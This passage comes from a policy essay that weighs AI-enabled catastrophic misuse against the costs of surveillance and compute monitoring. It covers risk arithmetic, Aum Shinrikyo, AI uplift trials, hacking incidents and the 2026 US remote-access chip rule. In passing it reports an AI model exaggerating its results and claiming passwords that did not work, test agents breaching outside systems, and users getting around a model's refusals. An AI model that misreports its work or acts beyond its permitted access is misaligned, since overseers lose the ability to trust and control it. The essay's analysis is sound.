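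Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, had reached a related position in *Catastrophe* (2004). He argued that governments neglect extreme risks because they are hard to picture and rarely materialise during a politician's term of office. He valued the loss from human extinction at a deliberately low $600 trillion, so even a 1 in 10 million annual chance of it had an expected cost of $60 million a year. He weighed civil liberties in the same way, arguing that a government should curtail them as far as the gain in security exceeds the loss of freedom, and he thought the threat of bioterrorism justified curtailing them further than before.

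How far Bostrom's argument supports monitoring AI depends first on whether AI makes mass killing nearly as easy as the glass-and-battery bomb would. That remains open, given the uncertainty about material barriers that Bengio and colleagues noted. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom took the urn too literally. He argues that engineers develop technologies step by step from related ones, so researchers could map where dangerous technologies lie before anyone builds them, and governments could direct research away from them. He grants that critics may find such a map too complex to draw, and that nobody has yet come close to completing one.

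Even if AI creates a vulnerable world, moderate monitoring would do little to protect it. Suppose ten groups a year attempted a civilization-ending attack, each with a 50% chance of success. If monitoring stopped two of them, the chance that at least one of the other eight succeeded would still be 99.6%. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilization if they could might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. His argument therefore supports either near-total surveillance or narrow measures that delay the danger. A programme that stops one plot in five is easier to justify when attempts are rare, because each plot it stops may be the only one for decades.

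### Large losses and tiny probabilities

A large enough loss can make almost any measure look worthwhile. The wearable cameras Bostrom describes would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. A disaster that killed 15% of them would cost nearly $8,000 trillion if each life is valued at the American figure Mueller and Stewart use. If the cameras halved the risk, they would break even at an annual probability of such a disaster of about 1 in 3,500, not counting the loss of privacy.

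Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with an enormous number of happy days. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can raise the promise until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. A security agency can argue for surveillance in much the same way, because it can always imagine a worse epidemic.

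Supporters of monitoring can reply that bioterrorism, unlike the mugger's magic, is a believable threat. Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons. An annual probability of 1 in 400 is also within the range that engineers routinely consider when designing flood defences. The mugging objection is strongest against probabilities so small that no evidence could distinguish them from zero, and it is no reason to ignore a danger that people have already tried to cause.

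A cruder mistake is to treat a small probability as a certainty. The journalist Ron Suskind describes an example in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney was told that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda obtain a nuclear weapon. He said that if there was a 1% chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain. For a $1 trillion loss, a 1% annual chance is an expected harm of $10 billion a year. Treating the loss as certain multiplies that figure by 100, which makes a $500 billion programme seem well worth its cost.

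Bostrom describes how, under such a rule, a frightened state might jail anyone judged, from unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. At that threshold, it would jail 99 innocent people for each real plotter. He expects that the public would support this after a few cities had been destroyed, but support from frightened people wouldn't show that the policy was right.

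### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but there is no past extinction by AI to count. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is personal judgement, but the events are so rare that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting them. In one large forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other questions gave a median of 0.38%.

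Narayanan and Kapoor are criticising estimates of extinction risk, whereas a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen has at least some historical precedents. How much can be learned from a record with few or no incidents is a separate problem. But their objection also applies to many estimates of catastrophic misuse, and an eightfold gap between estimates, like the one in the tournament, would be enough to change whether many programmes seem justified. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

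The break-even method partly answers them, because it requires knowing only whether the probability exceeds a threshold. If all serious estimates fall on the same side of the threshold, their disagreements don't matter. If they fall on both sides, the government still has to decide. Posner observed that anyone can work out the probability implied by what a government spends, and the same is true of a refusal to spend. A government that rejects the $10 billion programme against a $20 trillion loss is acting as if the annual probability were below 0.25%, or as if the harm to privacy had raised the threshold.

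In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected both the one percent doctrine and the neglect of unlikely disasters. Where officials can estimate probabilities, he would have them start from expected harm and perhaps add a margin for catastrophes, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss. Where officials cannot estimate probabilities, he would sometimes use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Maximin* (2020) limited the rule to cases where the worst outcome is grave and removing it does not itself impose very heavy losses.

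A register of large chip purchases could meet these conditions, because it would be cheap and would affect few people. Recording everyone's conversations would be less likely to meet them, partly because of the chilling effect and partly because the recording could create new dangers. Sunstein's general complaint about precaution is that people focus on the danger they want to prevent and overlook the dangers the precaution creates.

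### Totalitarian rule as a second catastrophe

Bryan Caplan, an economist, described the gravest of those dangers in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that past totalitarian governments did not last, partly because their founders died and their successors relaxed the system, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Contact with freer and richer countries also undermined them. New technology could help rulers detect disloyalty, choose dependable successors or simply live longer, and a single world government would have no freer neighbours. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if only one country remained.

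These are personal guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to them as much as to forecasts of an engineered epidemic. Estimates of the two risks must therefore be accepted or rejected together, so a person who rejects all such numbers cannot use Caplan's to argue against surveillance. Suppose lasting tyranny would be as bad as a $200 trillion loss. If the $10 billion monitoring programme raised the annual probability of tyranny by 1 in 20,000, it would add $10 billion a year in expected harm. That would double the total cost and raise the break-even probability for a $20 trillion attack from 0.25% to 0.5%.

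Bostrom replies that engineers could design the system so that several independent parties had to agree before anyone saw the data, and so that each official saw only what was necessary. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in panic after an attack. Even if surveillance did raise the risk of tyranny, he thinks that could be worth accepting in return for general protection against easy means of mass killing. But he also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system, even if run scrupulously for years, would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool in the wrong hands. Safeguards that require several institutions to consent are weakest when one faction controls all those institutions, which is the situation they are supposed to guard against.

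Ćirković adds that tyranny may produce the attackers that surveillance is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, oppressive monitoring removes less risk than its designers expect, because it stops some plotters but creates others. But his main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how many real attackers repression has radicalized.

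The danger of tyranny also depends on what is monitored. A ruler who inherited a register of data centres would learn who could train large AI models, which might help him suppress rival companies, but he would learn little about ordinary citizens. If he inherited years of private conversations stored under people's names, he could search them for opponents as soon as he took office.

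## What few or no incidents can show

As far as the public knows, nobody has yet used AI to kill thousands of people or shut down a country's essential services. This doesn't prove that the danger is small, as opponents of monitoring may claim. Nor would a run of hacked banks or a suspected poison plot prove that a catastrophe is near, as supporters may claim. Simple arithmetic shows how mistaken the first claim is.

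### The most that a quiet record excludes

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the quiet record with capable chatbots is about four years long. Let p be the chance of a catastrophic attack in any one year, and assume that it stays the same and that one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of one quiet year is 1 − p, and the chance of n quiet years in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians then ask how high p could be before such a record would need a 1-in-20 stroke of luck. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

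p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Four years without a catastrophe exclude, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above 53%, or more than one catastrophe every two years. Hardly anyone believes the danger is that large. Thirty such years would exclude probabilities above about 10%. It would take about 1,200 to exclude 0.25%, the probability at which the earlier $10 billion programme broke even against a $20 trillion attack.

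Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has caused no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder written for them, recommends a shortcut that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a complication, its probability is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 30 operations without a complication, the rate could still be as high as 10%. The shortcut overstates the limit when n is very small. For four years without an incident, it gives 75% instead of 53%.

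The 53% limit means that if the yearly risk were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing four years without an incident. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk is lower. Working out how probable a given level of risk is also requires an earlier belief about that risk.

### Why the starting belief dominates

Consider someone who thinks the annual risk is either 10% or 0.1% and gives the two equal odds. Four quiet years had a 66% chance of happening under the higher risk (0.9⁴) and a 99.6% chance under the lower one (0.999⁴). Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what actually happened, so the new probability of the higher risk is

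(0.5 × 0.656) / (0.5 × 0.656 + 0.5 × 0.996) ≈ 40%

The years with few or no incidents have lowered the probability from 50% to 40%. The last three columns of the table show the same calculation for people with different starting beliefs.

| Quiet years | Annual risks excluded at 95% confidence | Belief in the 10% risk, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
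| 4 | above 53% | 86% | 40% | 7% |
| 10 | above 26% | 76% | 26% | 4% |
| 30 | above 9.5% | 28% | 4% | 0.5% |

A worried analyst and a sceptic who began 90% and 10% confident in the higher risk are still almost as far apart after four years, although they have seen the same record and neither has made an error. Their conclusions also depend on which hypotheses they consider. The sceptic in the table still has to plan for an average annual risk of about 0.8%, three times the 0.25% break-even point, and nearly all of it comes from the 7% probability the sceptic still gives the higher risk. A sceptic who had never taken a 10% risk seriously would plan for 0.1% and reject the programme.

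There are several neutral starting beliefs, or priors, and they give different estimates. A person who treats every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely will, after four years without an incident, estimate an average annual risk of 17%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 10%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out such conflicts in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They also warn that people who use a neutral prior or a 95% upper limit to be cautious can make worse decisions as a result. They advise putting everything already known into the prior and stating it openly. For catastrophic misuse, that means including the history of earlier attempts and the experiments on how much AI helps.

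### When the record misleads

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) uses the assassinations of American presidents to show how this can mislead. In 1864 nobody had killed a president in office, so a forecaster who relied on history alone would have expected no killings in the next 40 years. Assassins killed Lincoln in 1865, Garfield in 1881 and McKinley in 1901. By the formula, the 75 years without an assassination since Washington took office had ruled out annual risks above 3.9%, but the rate over the next 40 years was 7.5%. Part of the difference may have been bad luck, since a steady 3.9% risk would produce three or more killings in 40 years about one time in five. But the Civil War had also changed the country.

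AI changes quickly. The chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so quiet years with those chatbots are poor evidence about the risk from the agents. If the abilities that matter appeared only a year ago, there is only one year of relevant evidence, and a single year without incidents rules out only annual risks above 95%, at 95% confidence.

The worst attack so far can also be a poor guide to the worst one possible, because losses from terrorism are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme attacks account for much of the total. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people by their count, and the next deadliest, a set of truck bombs in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. They removed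 the New York attack from the data and fitted several curves to the remaining attacks that had killed at least ten people, repeating this on thousands of random resamples to allow for how few large attacks there were. They put the chance of at least one attack on the scale of New York over the whole period at between 11% and 35%, depending on the curve. On one of the curves, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^−1.4, so an attack ten times as deadly is only about 25 times as rare. Data from before September 2001 gave a similar result, so an attack that killed thousands was already a realistic possibility when the deadliest so far had killed a few hundred.

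This method extrapolates from many smaller attacks, and no such series exists for AI-assisted biological attacks. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks of every size have been rare. Their forecasts also depend heavily on how common ordinary terrorism is. For the ten years from 2012, they gave a 4 to 12% chance of another attack on that scale if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, and a 19 to 46% chance if there were about 2,000.

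Some attacks go unrecorded because nobody notices them. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the Japanese sect sprayed what it believed were biological weapons around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not discover the spraying until after the sect's nerve gas attack in 1995. In 1994, an analyst counting past biological attacks would have missed all of these.

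Other plots are missing from the data because someone stopped them. Clauset and Woodard count only attacks that took place, so their estimates already reflect whatever governments were doing to prevent terrorism. That makes them the right figures for judging a new monitoring programme. They don't show how many attacks there would be without an existing defence, so a government couldn't use them to justify abolishing one on the ground that nothing had happened.

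Finally, a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it, so people will never find one in their past, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. It matters for estimating the risk of human extinction but hardly at all for the attacks at issue here, because even a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave 85% to record it.

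### What would count against the threat

A sceptic can fairly object that this list makes the claim of a threat impossible to refute, if a lack of attacks only ever means that plots were foiled, hidden or still to come. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, but argues that this should not end the inquiry. Continuing the inquiry is reasonable as long as some finding could end it.

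Investigators can test each explanation for why there have been few or no incidents. If new models have made attacks easier, novices who use them should do better in laboratory trials, and several large trials without any improvement would be evidence against the threat. If agencies are foiling plots, there should be arrests, seized materials and court files. An agency that must keep cases secret can show them to an independent reviewer with a security clearance, who can at least publish the number of cases. Hidden attacks tend to surface later through confessions or stored samples, as Aum Shinrikyo's did. If the danger resembles ordinary terrorism, small and botched attacks should greatly outnumber catastrophes.

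Failed plots are therefore much more informative than years without a catastrophe. Assume, as an invented figure, that ten failed plots come to light for every catastrophe. A 10% annual risk of catastrophe then implies about one exposed plot a year, so four years without any would be very surprising. Suppose someone starts out thinking the annual risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Four years without a catastrophe would lower their probability of the higher risk from 50% to 40%. If no plots were exposed in that time either, it would fall to about 1%, but a single confirmed plot would raise it to 56%. A government that wants to estimate the risk should put a lot of effort into establishing which reported plots were real.

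Likewise, an alarming incident supports a higher estimate of the risk only if it would have been less likely were the risk lower. Criminals would use AI to rob banks whether the annual chance of a catastrophe was 10% or 0.1%, so another robbery should hardly change anyone's estimate. Reports may also become more frequent simply because AI developers have begun to look for misuse and publish what they find.

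Any case raises four separate questions: whether someone intended mass harm, whether they were capable of it, whether they tried, and what harm followed.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to carry out attacks with unconventional weapons, and it had far more resources than most terrorists. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on such weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* with the help of insiders, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, draws on it in his own account.

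In 1990 the Aum Shinrikyo sect brewed perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Members sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, but it affected nobody. One member reportedly fell into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. Three years later the sect sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings, using a vaccine strain that appears to have harmed nobody. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the sect's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

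Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons did work. The sarin it released on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. CNAS, the Washington think tank that published Danzig's study, reports his explanation in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that growing bacteria takes hands-on skill, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. If he is right, written advice from a chatbot may help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, although chemical weapons can't spread from person to person.

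Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded from the sect's failure that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons may be much harder than many had claimed. Bleek is less reassured, because he blames the failure as much on the sect's bungling as on the difficulty of the task. He also thinks the sect would have failed at several later stages even if it had obtained a dangerous strain. Help with a single step would therefore not have rescued the programme, so the risk from AI depends on whether it can help with many steps.

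The sect's size also caused it problems. In 1990 the police, who knew nothing about its weapons, arrested three of its leaders for land fraud. The sect thought a raid would follow and dismantled its weapons facilities. A large group can recruit specialists, but it also attracts attention. Small groups rarely combine the wish to kill at random with the necessary skill, materials and secrecy. The worry is that AI could give a small group the skill that a large one gets by recruiting specialists, though it would not supply the materials.

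The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five of them, apparently came from someone who already had the skill and the materials. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army research institute, had acted alone. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill involved, and said the preparation could have taken from two or three days to several months. The council didn't review the rest of the criminal case. If the Justice Department was right, the letters are evidence about trusted experts and give little indication of what a novice with a chatbot could do.

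According to Bleek, these are the only two known cases in which people outside governments tried to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax. Neither caused mass casualties, but two failures are almost no evidence about whether a third attempt would succeed. The same formula, applied to attempts instead of years, rules out only a success rate above 78%. Counting each of Aum's releases separately would add little evidence, because most failed for the same reasons.

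### Trials of AI help in biology

Experiments can measure how much AI would help an attacker before any attack happens. Early experiments tested planning on paper. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which access to GPT-4 improved accuracy at most slightly compared with the internet alone, and the difference could have been due to chance. The research institute RAND likewise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

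Newer models do much better on work that people can finish at a computer. The same review reports a 2026 study, covering eight sets of tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents working without a novice on three tasks, including designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In a physical check, a robot following one model's instructions assembled DNA correctly. These studies measured capability, and nobody in them intended or attempted harm.

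The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic code, with a virus used in gene therapy standing in for a dangerous one. No one taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

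The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Among those with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

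The trial had only nine successes, which gave it the same weakness as a short record with few or no incidents. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. They calculated that, with so few finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they therefore pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is very unlikely, given these results, that these models increased success on these tasks tenfold, but the results can't show whether the models slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

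If the estimate applied fully to real plots, an annual risk of 0.1% would rise to 0.14%, or to 0.26% at the top of the range, just above the break-even point used earlier. This calculation is crude. The participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, so their task was easier than a real plotter's. But a real plotter could spend years on the work, and AI might encourage more people to try.

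The models have also changed since the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, analyzed the participants' conversations with the AI. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use, and that 2026 models gave more accurate answers. This weakens the comforting explanation that novices failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, goes further and argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Only another trial with current models can show whether better advice would lead to more successes, since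 participants would still have to ask the right questions and carry out the answers.

AI developers run their own tests before releasing a model, and a small test can easily seem more reassuring than it is. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either the company's new model or a rival's, Kimi K3. Reflection wrote that, because the sample was small and included one extreme result, it could conclude only that neither model gave material help. But a small sample makes it harder to rule out material help, and comparing two models can't show whether both help more than the internet does. Reflection treats the test as one piece of evidence among several, and notes that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

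### Intrusions and suspected plots

Evidence of actual misuse is strongest for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored, had used its programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. AI did 80 to 90% of the work in this operation, as mentioned earlier. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The company published few technical details that outsiders could check. The group had intent and capability and made an attempt, but its aim was espionage.

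In a second case, the security company CrowdStrike reported on 7 October 2026 that one attacker had used Artex, a free AI tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems, to steal data from several South Korean financial institutions within about two weeks. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that attackers had targeted at least nine banks since late September, though CrowdStrike did not attribute all of those attacks to this person. Shinhan Bank lost the data of about 25,000 customers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) puts the number for Yegaram Savings Bank at 40,000 people.

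*Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the attacker relied mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although headlines stressed Claude's role. He asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and had it write a CV that probably contained his own details. CrowdStrike found these conversations because he had left the files on publicly accessible servers. The case is good evidence that AI lets one person attack several banks quickly, but weak evidence about catastrophe, because he stole data and left the banks running. Halting payments across a country would require disabling many well-defended systems at once and keeping them disabled.

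AI agents have also broken into systems without any human attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Business Times reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health statistics website in June. These incidents are evidence of what AI agents can do, and a person who wanted to do harm might be able to direct the same skills at a target, but the incidents don't show how many such people there are.

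The recent cases in biology are harder to interpret because the researchers' intent is unclear. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, and some found ways around its refusals. One group planned to alter a bird flu virus to make it spread more easily among mammals. That could be weapons work, but legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, told The Guardian that in such cases AI amplifies expertise that people already have.

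Digi24 also describes an Indian case from 2025 that comes closer to an attempt. Police suspected a doctor and several others of planning to make ricin, a deadly poison, with kitchen equipment, and of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn how. It isn't clear whether the answers helped. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even a successful attack might have fallen far short of a catastrophe. Whether this counts as a failed catastrophic plot is a matter of judgement, and in the earlier calculation that judgement moves the probability of a 10% annual risk from about 1% to 56%. We would learn more from court evidence about what the suspects intended, what the chatbots told them and how far they got than from several more years without an incident.

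## Monitoring computing power

The hackers and suspected plotters in these cases used AI models that other people had trained. Monitoring computing power mainly applies earlier, when a developer trains a new model, although it can also show who rents enough chips to run one on a large scale. How much it intrudes on privacy depends on whether the monitor counts chips, identifies customers or reads their data.

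### What each kind of monitoring reveals

The table runs from the least intrusive kind of monitoring to the most intrusive.

| Kind of monitoring | What the watcher learns | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought which chips, how many, and for delivery where | Companies that buy advanced chips |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is now | Owners of those chips |
| Cloud customer checks | A customer's name, owners, address and means of payment | People and companies that rent chips |
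| Usage totals | How many chips a customer used and for how long | The same customers |
| Classification of workloads | Whether the chips were probably training a model, running one or doing something else | The same customers |
| Inspection of code and data | What the model is, what it learned from and perhaps what it is for | Customers, and anyone whose records are in the data |

The United States already collects some records of chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has made it harder to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks smugglers may divert them from there. Suppliers can still sell to US-owned companies in those countries without a licence if they report each sale. The monthly reports name the companies involved and their ultimate parents and give the product,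 quantity, destination and date, according to National Law Review, but they don't cover what the chips will compute.

A sales record goes out of date when the buyer resells the chip. Location verification would detect this. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location verification in advanced chips sold abroad. But the method does not show who is using the chip, since a customer in Shanghai can rent one that stays in Singapore.

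Cloud companies already know how much computing each customer uses, because they charge by the chip and the hour. They can roughly estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. They can sometimes infer the kind of work too. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange data in a regular rhythm, whereas the load on a chatbot service rises and falls with its users' daily routines. These inferences can be wrong, because a big climate simulation might look like training, and a customer could vary the pattern of a training run to hide it.

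Only inspection is likely to reveal what a customer is using computing power for, such as training a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses. But it also exposes the most private information. A hospital's training data, for example, may contain the records of patients who have never heard of the cloud company. The large providers have made inspection difficult. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and offer "confidential computing", which processes data in a sealed part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot read.

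### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies can cut off a customer at any time, which chip sellers can't do once they have sold a chip. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) used this difference to propose that the US government require cloud companies to verify customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, keep records on them, and report those that seem high-risk. The threshold would change with the technology to keep other developers outside the scheme. The government would need its own experts to run the scheme with the industry. It would also have to bring in other countries, or customers could rent abroad.

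Lu lists ways around such checks, drawing partly on Egan and Heim. Customers could lie, use stolen documents, hide behind a shell company or buy someone else's verified account. They could also split a large project into pieces that are each below the threshold, as money launderers split deposits. Splitting a project is harder than splitting deposits, because chips training one model must constantly exchange data, and slow links between providers would delay the training.

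In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed its own version. According to Lu, the draft would require US cloud companies to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large model with abilities that could help in malicious cyber activity. Each report would include the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). The draft also drew on an order from the first Trump administration that called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order on which the reporting duty was based. Lu, writing later that year, still calls the proposal a draft.

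The draft's main weakness was its test for which models were dangerous. It counted spreading misinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving away passwords or access) as "malicious cyber activity", and almost any good language model can write a convincing fake email. A cloud company would therefore have had to report nearly every large foreign training run or judge each model's abilities for itself, and the draft left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide how. A numerical threshold avoids that difficulty. The draft also covered only foreigners, so an American planning an attack would not have appeared in any report.

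### The rule of November 2026

The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is an export control. US law already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in data centres in South-East Asia. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

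The central provision sets its threshold in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

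Separate data centres count as one if they share work as a single system. The licence requirement also continues after the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold two years after its chips arrive, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one.

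Sellers can't protect themselves by not asking questions. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes the passage on ownership, under which the seller is expected to collect information about how the data centre checks its own customers. Those checks must establish whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by someone in Macau or an embargoed country. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The threshold limits how many companies need a licence, but the data centre may still ask every customer about ownership, including a university that rents ten chips.

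The rule has two large gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never been exported. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a definition limited to software that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. A Chinese retailer may therefore rent any number of chips in Singapore to recommend products, but the data centre needs a licence if the retailer uses the same chips to write product descriptions.

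The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered chips used mainly by a remote Chinese customer. National Law Review calls this a retroactive prohibition. A court applying the European four-step test would consider this uncertainty before proportionality, because an intrusive measure first needs a clear basis in law.

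### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed 12 million. Four racks of the newer GB300, with 72 chips each, also exceed it.

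Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If 758 H100s reach 40% of their peak speed, they perform

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

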